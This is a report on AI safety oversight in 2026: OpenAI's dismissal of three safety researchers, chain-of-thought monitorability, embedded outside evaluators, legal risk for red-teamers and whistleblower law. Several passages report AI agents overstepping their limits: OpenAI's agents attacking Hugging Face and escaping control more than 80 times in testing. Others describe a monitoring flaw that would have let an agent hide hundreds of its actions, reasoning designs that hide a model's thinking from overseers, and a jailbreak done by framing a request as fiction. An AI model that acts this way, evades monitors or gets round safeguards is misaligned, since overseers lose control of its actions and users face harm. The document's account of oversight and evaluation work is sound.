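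This could hurt a peaceful critic even if no one at an AI company intends it. Suppose a graduate student speaks at a rally outside Anthropic's offices, and a monitoring firm's report names her next to someone who has threatened to bring a gun. If the report reaches a federal agency, an official who knows nothing else about her may treat her as a suspect. The consequences could be severe if she is on a visa. There is no public evidence that this has happened to an AI safety researcher.

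Safety researchers attend such protests. In July 2026, hundreds of people marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to protest against the risks of advanced AI. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organizations. Boguslaw argues that this lawful march fits the criteria RANE, Kroll and Liferaft use to choose what to watch. Anthropic could ease the same worry about its own list by publishing what puts a person on it, whether attending a protest is ever enough, how long a name stays there and who outside the company can see it.

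## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's investigators questioned several employees about a suspected leak. On October 1, the company fired three of them, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers said this was a pretext and that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers.

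OpenAI has not publicly identified the information they allegedly mishandled, and it holds most of the evidence that could show who is right.

### What monitorability means

Since late 2024 OpenAI has built "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. People or other AI systems can check these steps, known as a chain of thought, for signs of trouble such as a plan to cheat on a test.

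Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect a model's misbehavior from the records the model leaves, especially its written reasoning. Monitorability falls when more of the model's reasoning happens in internal numbers that nobody can read, or when what the model writes stops matching what it does.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called the readable chain of thought a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Korbak and Balesni wrote it before they joined OpenAI, and their co-authors included Wang and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to The Next Web (2026), the paper recommended that developers test how well people can monitor each model, publish the results, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to release the model.

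OpenAI agreed with much of this. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, by Melody Guan, Miles Wang and colleagues (2026), described it as an important part of the company's safety strategy. But a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may have to give up a design that would make them more capable, and a competitor might not do the same.

### Disputes over access and hidden reasoning

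After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let METR investigate and made Korbak its main technical contact. Managers disagreed about how much METR should see. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak said he had warned internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

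METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research and had also co-written the 2025 paper on monitorability. Korbak said he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the messaging app Signal.

Greenblatt was also involved in another debate that summer. He had drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that let models reason for longer while writing less down. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed this second proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He said he also shared it with Greenblatt, after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to talk to him about it.

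Wang mainly advocated slowing AI development. She and more than a thousand other employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in July calling for this. She and her two colleagues later wrote that she had coined the term "pacing" for it.

All three also expressed alarm publicly shortly before OpenAI fired them. Zvi Mowshowitz collects some of their posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Wang wrote that it was hard to overstate the danger of rushing toward AI that improves itself. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%. Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy to be allowed to say so. His post is some evidence in OpenAI's favor, because it suggests the company had tolerated his open criticism until then.

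### The leak investigation

On September 1 The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", but said he worried about an industry-wide race to build models that nobody could monitor.

The story soon reached Congress. In a letter dated September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how it had assessed the effect of "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" on oversight of its agents. Recurrence generally means that a model passes its internal results back through itself before writing anything, so more of its work can happen without appearing in the text it writes. OpenAI had reason to want to find the story's source, both because the story concerned a closely guarded design and because it had brought political trouble.

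Within weeks an OpenAI official announced an internal investigation. Security officers called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and some other employees, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The officers found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later the company summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

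Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to October 1. The main events ran as follows:

| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; METR's inquiry follows, with Korbak as technical contact |
| August | Balesni and colleagues propose that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning |
| Late August | METR publishes its report on the attack |
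| September 1 | The Information reports on Astra's design |
| September 12 | Sam Altman promises outside evaluators "employee-like access" |
| Later in September | OpenAI opens its leak investigation and checks the researchers' phones |
| September 29 | OpenAI signs a White House accord that includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |
| October 1 | OpenAI fires Korbak, Balesni and Wang |
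| October 7 | A research leader tells staff that the company agrees with the recommendations in the three's letter |
| October 8 | The three publish the letter |
| October 9 | OpenAI publicly defends the dismissals |

The sequence of events fits both accounts. The investigation began soon after a damaging news story, and it could have been a sincere search for the source or an opportunity for managers to remove people who had spent the summer arguing with them.

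### What each researcher was told

The accounts of the dismissal meetings come only from the researchers. OpenAI has made general statements about all three and a few narrower comments to reporters.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not approved, but using it was not the only reason |
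| Balesni | He was talking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared company secrets, and his managers knew about his work | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access, and she opened one sensitive message by mistake | The access itself was not a problem |

Korbak's October 8 post, which The Indian Express reproduced, mentioned his communication with METR but not Signal. He and Balesni later told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI leaders had cited their disappearing messages as a reason. The two versions are compatible, because Greenblatt was working for METR and a manager could have meant the Signal chats with him. But the October post didn't reveal that the company objected to the use of disappearing messages as well as to the contact itself.

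In its October 9 statement, OpenAI referred to a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company may have meant the Signal chats, or something that neither side has made public. It told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI's language had become harsher, but the company still hadn't described any specific incident.

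Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak called them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and people who handle sensitive material have good reason not to leave it on their phones. But investigators also had reason to object, because they could no longer check what the researchers had told a suspected leaker. The researchers, in turn, lost what may have been the best proof of their innocence.

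Greenblatt denied being The Information's source and said he never shares confidential information with reporters. His denial doesn't address the separate suspicion that an OpenAI employee told him about a secret model design without permission, which could have broken company rules even if he repeated it to no one. The three researchers' denial is broader, because they say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

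Wang's case is different because it involves no outside evaluator. She said OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox so she could help with recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year before her dismissal. According to Financial Express, she wrote that IT did not act, and that her phone's mail app mixed the two inboxes. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, told the executive immediately and again asked IT to remove her access.

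An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company did not have a problem with the access itself, which makes its reason for firing Wang harder to understand. OpenAI might have objected to how often she opened the messages or what she did with them, but it hasn't said so. Wang said she did not share the contents with anyone.

All three said OpenAI never told them in writing what information they were supposed to have mishandled. Legal caution is a more likely explanation than the company's policy of keeping employment matters private, because a written reason can become evidence in a lawsuit. The privacy policy would explain withholding the details from the public, but not from the employees themselves. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three directly if it had specific concerns, and predicted that it wouldn't.

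Both sides accept that OpenAI investigated and fired the three, that Korbak worked with METR for the company, that some of the three used Signal, and that Wang had access to the inbox. Outsiders can't check what the Signal messages contained, what managers said in the dismissal meetings or what OpenAI's rules were at the time.

### The letter of October 8

The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members and to three bodies that advise on or oversee its safety work. Mowshowitz quotes its three main recommendations:

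- OpenAI should keep its September promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and should not use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning it.
- It should preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models.
- It should continue to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

The recommendation on monitorability was the most demanding because OpenAI could not fully keep such a promise while moving to designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. OpenAI replied that preserving monitorability would require "an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". In doing so, it recognized that a company acting alone could lose ground to its competitors, but it left unclear what it would do if the others refused.

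The letter also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI had said the three broke "clear policies". They wrote that the Hugging Face inquiry was unprecedented and that the company had been developing its internal policies as it went.

The letter's wording leaves open the possibility that Korbak and Balesni broke a rule. It said that Korbak believed he was following OpenAI's policies and norms, and that Balesni acted within the company's norms "as they stood at the time". Someone could act in good faith under unsettled rules and still do something the written policy forbids. OpenAI said it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so it presumably decided that their conduct was something worse.

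In the October 7 memo, the research leader said the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Wang replied, "Let's see how that pans out." Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support for all three whether or not it was sincere. He thought clear rules for working with outsiders would be a better early test of the company's intentions.

### How colleagues and outside groups reacted

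METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It has not publicly confirmed or disputed Korbak's account of his work, although it may know more about his communications than anyone else outside OpenAI. It was negotiating further access to the company, which gave it reason to be careful. It later hired Greenblatt. METR and Redwood told The Wall Street Journal that they take confidentiality seriously.

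Former OpenAI employees were harsher. Pamela Mishkin wrote that the firings would discourage employees from any dissent and undermine the promise to admit outside evaluators. Girish Sastry said the company had a habit of offering vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. Neither claimed to have seen the investigation's evidence, so their posts show their distrust of OpenAI more than what happened.

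When Mowshowitz first wrote about the case, he noted that nobody still at OpenAI had commented publicly. Employees might have been afraid, or might have known something that made the dismissals look reasonable. Korbak said to The Wall Street Journal that colleagues had told the three they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is secondhand. Such fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had fired the three for good reason, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't easily tell how to avoid doing the same.

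Three critics of industry self-regulation, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argued in the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. The contrast is awkward for OpenAI, but a promise to admit evaluators doesn't let each employee decide what to tell them. Even Anthropic, which announced in October that it would give METR staff "employee-like access", told its own employees not to share model architectures with them, saying that such designs had a high risk of leaking. OpenAI was therefore not unusual in wanting to protect this kind of information.

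### The contracts with outside evaluators

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from outside oversight, but it did not cut off METR. On October 22, METR and Redwood described a pilot at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, in which one researcher from each organization examined the company's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found a flaw that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this.

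On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organizations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ considerably:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether models try to undermine human control and whether anyone would be able to detect it from their reasoning.
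- **METR** is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also plans another test of the company's monitoring.
- **Transluce** has a six-week project to assess OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** analyzes what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says, although it will also publish some of them.

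Apollo's work is the most relevant to the researchers' concern about monitorability. OpenAI has also let Apollo explain publicly what limits it worked under, an improvement on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

The restrictions on talking to employees are more directly relevant to the dismissals. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with OpenAI staff whom the company has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also criticized evaluators' lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where they could see what employees tell one another.

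These rules partly meet the letter's request for clarity, since an unapproved employee now knows that a private conversation with an Apollo evaluator is not allowed. They also make it hard for that employee to give a confidential warning. Suppose an engineer thinks a test result is misleading and her manager won't listen. If she approaches Apollo, OpenAI will learn about it before she can properly explain the problem. Wang had said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

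Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to an approved employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

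### Lawsuits and official inquiries

The three researchers do not appear to have sued OpenAI, though they still might. They may also have complained to an agency, and such a complaint could remain confidential.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of developing dangerous models without enough oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is suing under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, not employment law, so a ruling would not decide why the researchers lost their jobs.

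The suit could still bring out records about how OpenAI treated internal safety warnings. The attorney general says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had been transparent and would keep working with the attorney general's office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The spokesperson added that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

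### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had fired two other researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov had spent time there before moving to reasoning research. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company had investigated internally, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

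Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI used this as a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to its board. Whether that is true depends partly on how sensitive the document was. But he knew which document the company objected to. Mowshowitz suggests that Aschenbrenner's case may have influenced how OpenAI handled the 2026 dismissals, because the company had told him exactly what he had done wrong and looked worse when he repeated it.

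In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive whom it accused of discrimination, not of leaking information. Her case resembles the October dismissals mainly because she had recently disagreed with the company about safety.

Sastry and other critics see a pattern in such cases. Six people in two and a half years is enough to justify suspicion, but there is an innocent explanation for part of it. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, since checking a company's work often requires independent help. They would therefore be disciplined under a strict confidentiality rule more often than other staff, even if OpenAI applied it fairly. Showing a pattern of retaliation would require comparing these cases with how the company treated other employees who shared similar information.

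### What would separate retaliation from a real breach

The most useful evidence would be the policy that applied in the summer of 2026 and any permissions OpenAI gave Korbak and Balesni. If a manager had approved their contact with Greenblatt without specifying a channel, using Signal would look like a minor mistake. OpenAI would have a much stronger case if it had told them in writing to use only its own systems.

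OpenAI's investigators could also say what they found on the phones. Messages describing a secret model design would support the dismissals, but messages that only arranged a meeting would not. If the chats have disappeared from Greenblatt's phone too, the investigators' notes or screenshots may be the best remaining evidence. An independent lawyer could examine them privately and publish only a conclusion, which would protect OpenAI's secrets.

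Wang's account should be easier to test. Her first request to IT would be dated, and the executive should have a record of when she reported the mistake. If both match her description, OpenAI would need to explain what else she did. Evidence that she had opened other sensitive messages without reporting them would seriously weaken her account.

It would also help to know how OpenAI treated the other employees whom investigators questioned. If an engineer who rarely spoke about safety had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher and received only a warning, that would suggest OpenAI punished the three for more than using such messages. If OpenAI had fired the engineer too, the confidentiality explanation would be more convincing.

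Internal messages about the decision could show whether managers discussed the researchers' advocacy and whether they wanted to remove any of the three before the leak investigation began. Learning that The Information's source was someone else would show that the original suspicion was wrong, but investigators could still have found a separate breach while pursuing it.

The researchers may have both broken a rule and annoyed their managers by pressing for more openness. If both are true, a retaliation claim under the "but-for" test, which applies to many such claims against private employers, would depend on whether OpenAI would have fired them for the same breach if they had never raised a concern.

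## Outside evaluators and testers: access, money and legal risk

Unlike an employee who loses her job, who can at least try to prove retaliation, an outside tester who loses access to a model usually has no legal claim, because the company never owed them access.

Many testers work through an ordinary paid account, which is enough to learn whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. They need the developer's help for deeper access, such as to an unreleased model or its training records. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers typically grant such access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. The developer can influence when the testers work, what they examine and what they publish. It can also close an account or decline the next request,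 often without giving a reason.

### How a test can break the rules

Suppose a graduate student wants to know whether a chatbot will help someone write software that steals passwords. The chatbot refuses when she asks directly, so she tries framing the request as a scene in a novel until it complies. This is a jailbreak, a common way to test a model's safeguards.

She has probably broken the terms of service she accepted. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy, for example, prohibited users from bypassing its guardrails to get harmful output without the company's prior authorization. The company could suspend her account immediately, and it could sue her for breach of contract, though it would have trouble showing what the test had cost it.

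An outside tester is less likely to face a claim of computer misuse. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, covers people who use a computer without authorization or exceed the authorization they have. It allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people don't exceed their authorization merely by misusing information they are allowed to reach. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a test for racial bias might not count as security research.

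The student's risk would grow if the company banned her and she continued under another name. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a firm violated the act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop.

Copyright law adds some uncertainty. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to get around digital locks on copyrighted works, and a company might argue that its safety filters are such locks. Researchers asked for an exemption for work on bias and other harmful AI output, which the Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024. The Copyright Office reasoned that much of this research doesn't involve breaking a lock, and that the researchers' main problem was the companies' control over accounts. If the office is right, the law poses little risk to the student, though she has no formal protection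 from it.

### Suspensions and threats on record

Only a few cases of AI companies acting against testers are well known. One involves Midjourney, which makes an image generator. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, showed that the generator would produce close copies of scenes from famous films. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in IEEE Spectrum that Midjourney banned him after he reported his first results, and again after he opened a new account.

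In September 2024 OpenAI emailed users who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, warning that they could lose access. According to Ars Technica, one of them was Marco Figueroa, who probed models as part of his job managing Mozilla's generative AI bug bounty programs, which reward people for reporting flaws.

In February 2024 OpenAI also accused the New York Times in court of paying someone to "hack" its products. OpenAI meant that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce Times articles. The Times was gathering evidence for its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but a safety researcher might use very similar prompts.

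There appears to be no public record of a frontier AI company suing someone over a good-faith safety test. This is only weak evidence that testers are safe, because a suspended researcher may not know which prompt caused the ban, and one who fears a lawsuit may drop a project without telling anyone. Social media companies have gone further against researchers. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising, and X later sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its reports.

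### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

A safe harbor is a promise or law that shields good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans if they follow stated rules. In the March 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and 22 co-authors, including Southen, asked AI companies to offer one. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

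In the legal part of their proposal, Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed accepted rules for reporting flaws. Some companies had already made such a promise to security researchers, but Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith. The proposed promise would not depend on the company's judgment alone.

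They also wanted a technical safe harbor to protect researchers' accounts. Companies often suspend users over their prompts, and a researcher's prompts can look the same as a criminal's. Under the proposal, universities or another trusted body would vet researchers in advance, and companies would give anyone they suspended a reason and a chance to appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the two safe harbors.

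Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI widened its promise to security researchers to include academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt the safe harbor authorize good-faith testing of their own systems and agree not to sue over it.

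Some developers also pay for jailbreaks. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 through HackerOne for methods that worked across many dangerous topics. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could defeat its safeguards on a set of biology questions, but it required participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. Testers under such an agreement have permission to test and may be paid, but they can't warn the public about what they find.

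*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another large group, proposed standard reports for the flaws testers find, disclosure programs that cover more than security bugs, and a way to pass reports to every company affected. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so a tester may otherwise have to find the right contact at each developer.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) contains a stronger commitment. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against the outside evaluators they admit, whether for testing or for publishing. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger public safety, among other conditions. A company generally can't delay publication for more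 than 30 business days. But each company sets its own criteria for admission, so the student with an ordinary account may not qualify.

### Could misusers hide behind it?

Someone trying to build a weapon could claim to be testing a model's safeguards. A company that had promised not to suspend researchers might then hesitate to close the account.

Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted" safe harbors for good-faith research and auditing. Auditors would have to follow established best practices to qualify, and the protection would have to avoid a "liability gap", presumably a situation in which someone is harmed and nobody can be held responsible. Brundage and colleagues separately propose accrediting auditors and creating a body that could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would benefit from such a system but also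 face more scrutiny.

The misuse objection is stronger against protecting accounts than against limiting lawsuits. A company that promised not to sue good-faith researchers could still sue a criminal, but a lawsuit can't take back dangerous instructions a model has already given him. Vetting testers in advance would reduce this risk but favor established groups. An artist such as Southen, with no institution behind him, might not have passed.

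### Who pays METR and Transluce

METR relies on donors and says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. One donor, a philanthropic program run by TED called the Audacious Project, pledged about $17 million in 2024. METR took no payment for a study of Anthropic that it finished in October 2026, but it accepted free tokens, the units in which companies charge for use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the tokens mostly to analyze data.

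The free tokens matter less than the access. METR could buy tokens or find a donor to pay for them, but only Anthropic can provide its internal data and interviews with its staff.

In 2026, METR's freedom to publish varied greatly from one agreement to another. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and publicly assessed whether the company's redactions were justified. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which non-public information METR could disclose. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report after the summer pilot there, but had agreed to publish only a broad summary.

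Companies can also limit the time evaluators have for their work. Investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry first had two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the investigators' own report acknowledged the problem.

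Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a similar financial arrangement. It says that neither the lab nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI for its six-week project there. OpenAI will pay for the computing and lend the evaluators devices and workspace. OpenAI also approves each team member, after checking for security problems and conflicts of interest, and decides whether to grant any further access the team requests.

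Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly and has run a joint business group with it under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fee, but a harsh report could still damage the joint business.

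Goodfire, one of the four groups working at OpenAI, also has commercial ties. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

### The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026

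On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Ten days later, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. A short delay is reasonable if a finding would help attackers, but without a deadline the company could also hold back a report because it is embarrassing.

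Negotiations over publication were difficult. Both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The fear has some basis. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But to explain a risk, an evaluator may need to disclose information that a competitor would want, such as how a company trains its models.

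Anthropic reportedly became more flexible as the talks went on. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun its embedded work. Anthropic is developing three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level they see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. METR is at the highest level, with access like an employee's and similar publication rights.

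OpenAI announced its own agreements a month later. The published terms of four of the arrangements at the two companies show how much they differ:

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question |
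| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

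The METR arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the September promises. Transluce says its access at OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work there would be narrower than METR had proposed. NPR reported that Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, told critics that the company was giving them "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". Deep access to some tools and models can still be much narrower than an employee's access.

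Transluce's most restrictive term is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce's staff find that an unreleased model deceives its users, they can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive an unredacted version of the report, but they can't tell the public. The public would then have to rely on the committee to act.

### Losing access after a critical finding

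The limits on vetoes and redactions should let METR and Apollo publish critical reports, but none of the published terms guarantees that an evaluator will keep its access after doing so.

An evaluator may therefore have to judge a company while hoping for more access from it, and can see what it might lose even if the company makes no threats. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may write its first report while still negotiating the broader assessment. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review.

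Publicity gives embedded evaluators some protection. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute to OpenAI executives or directly to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI could still end the relationship, but it would have trouble keeping that quiet. The EU code's ban on retaliation offers less help because it covers evaluations of models already on the market, and much of the embedded work concerns unreleased ones.

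Evaluators can also lose information if employees stop talking to them. Homewood and colleagues note that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management. OpenAI's staff may be less willing to do so after the company dismissed three safety researchers in October. One of the three says the company cited his contact with METR.

METR has already published one disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the company's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

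The same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Their agreement required Anthropic to let METR say so. The report included METR's highest-level conclusions in full and a table describing what important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

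Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He said that publishing exactly what was speeding up the company's research would help others go faster and make the risks worse, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also wrote that this study was separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment. METR had begun its embedded work three weeks earlier, and there is no public sign that Anthropic has reduced METR's access since.

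Anthropic could tolerate this finding fairly easily because METR agreed with the company about the overall risk. A report that gave Anthropic reason to delay a major release or its planned stock market debut would be harder to tolerate. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms for auditors, partly to stop companies from shopping for favorable terms. Standard terms could also guarantee auditors access for a fixed period and allow a company to end it early for a security breach, but not because it disliked an auditor's conclusion.

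## Whistleblower law: who is protected, and for telling whom

A whistleblower law protects a researcher only if she fits its definition of who is protected and reports a matter it covers to a person or agency it lists. She can be right about a danger and still have no claim because she told the wrong person. The law's value to her also depends on what she can recover if her employer retaliates.

The United States has no federal whistleblower statute for AI workers. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of serious danger as well as lawbreaking, but protects only government employees. Private-sector statutes mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as shareholder fraud. Staff at frontier AI companies, many of whom work in California, therefore depend mainly on state law.

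### Who can use California's SB 53

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies seldom publish how many calculations they use, so an employee may not know whether her company has passed the threshold. The legal research group LawAI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI.

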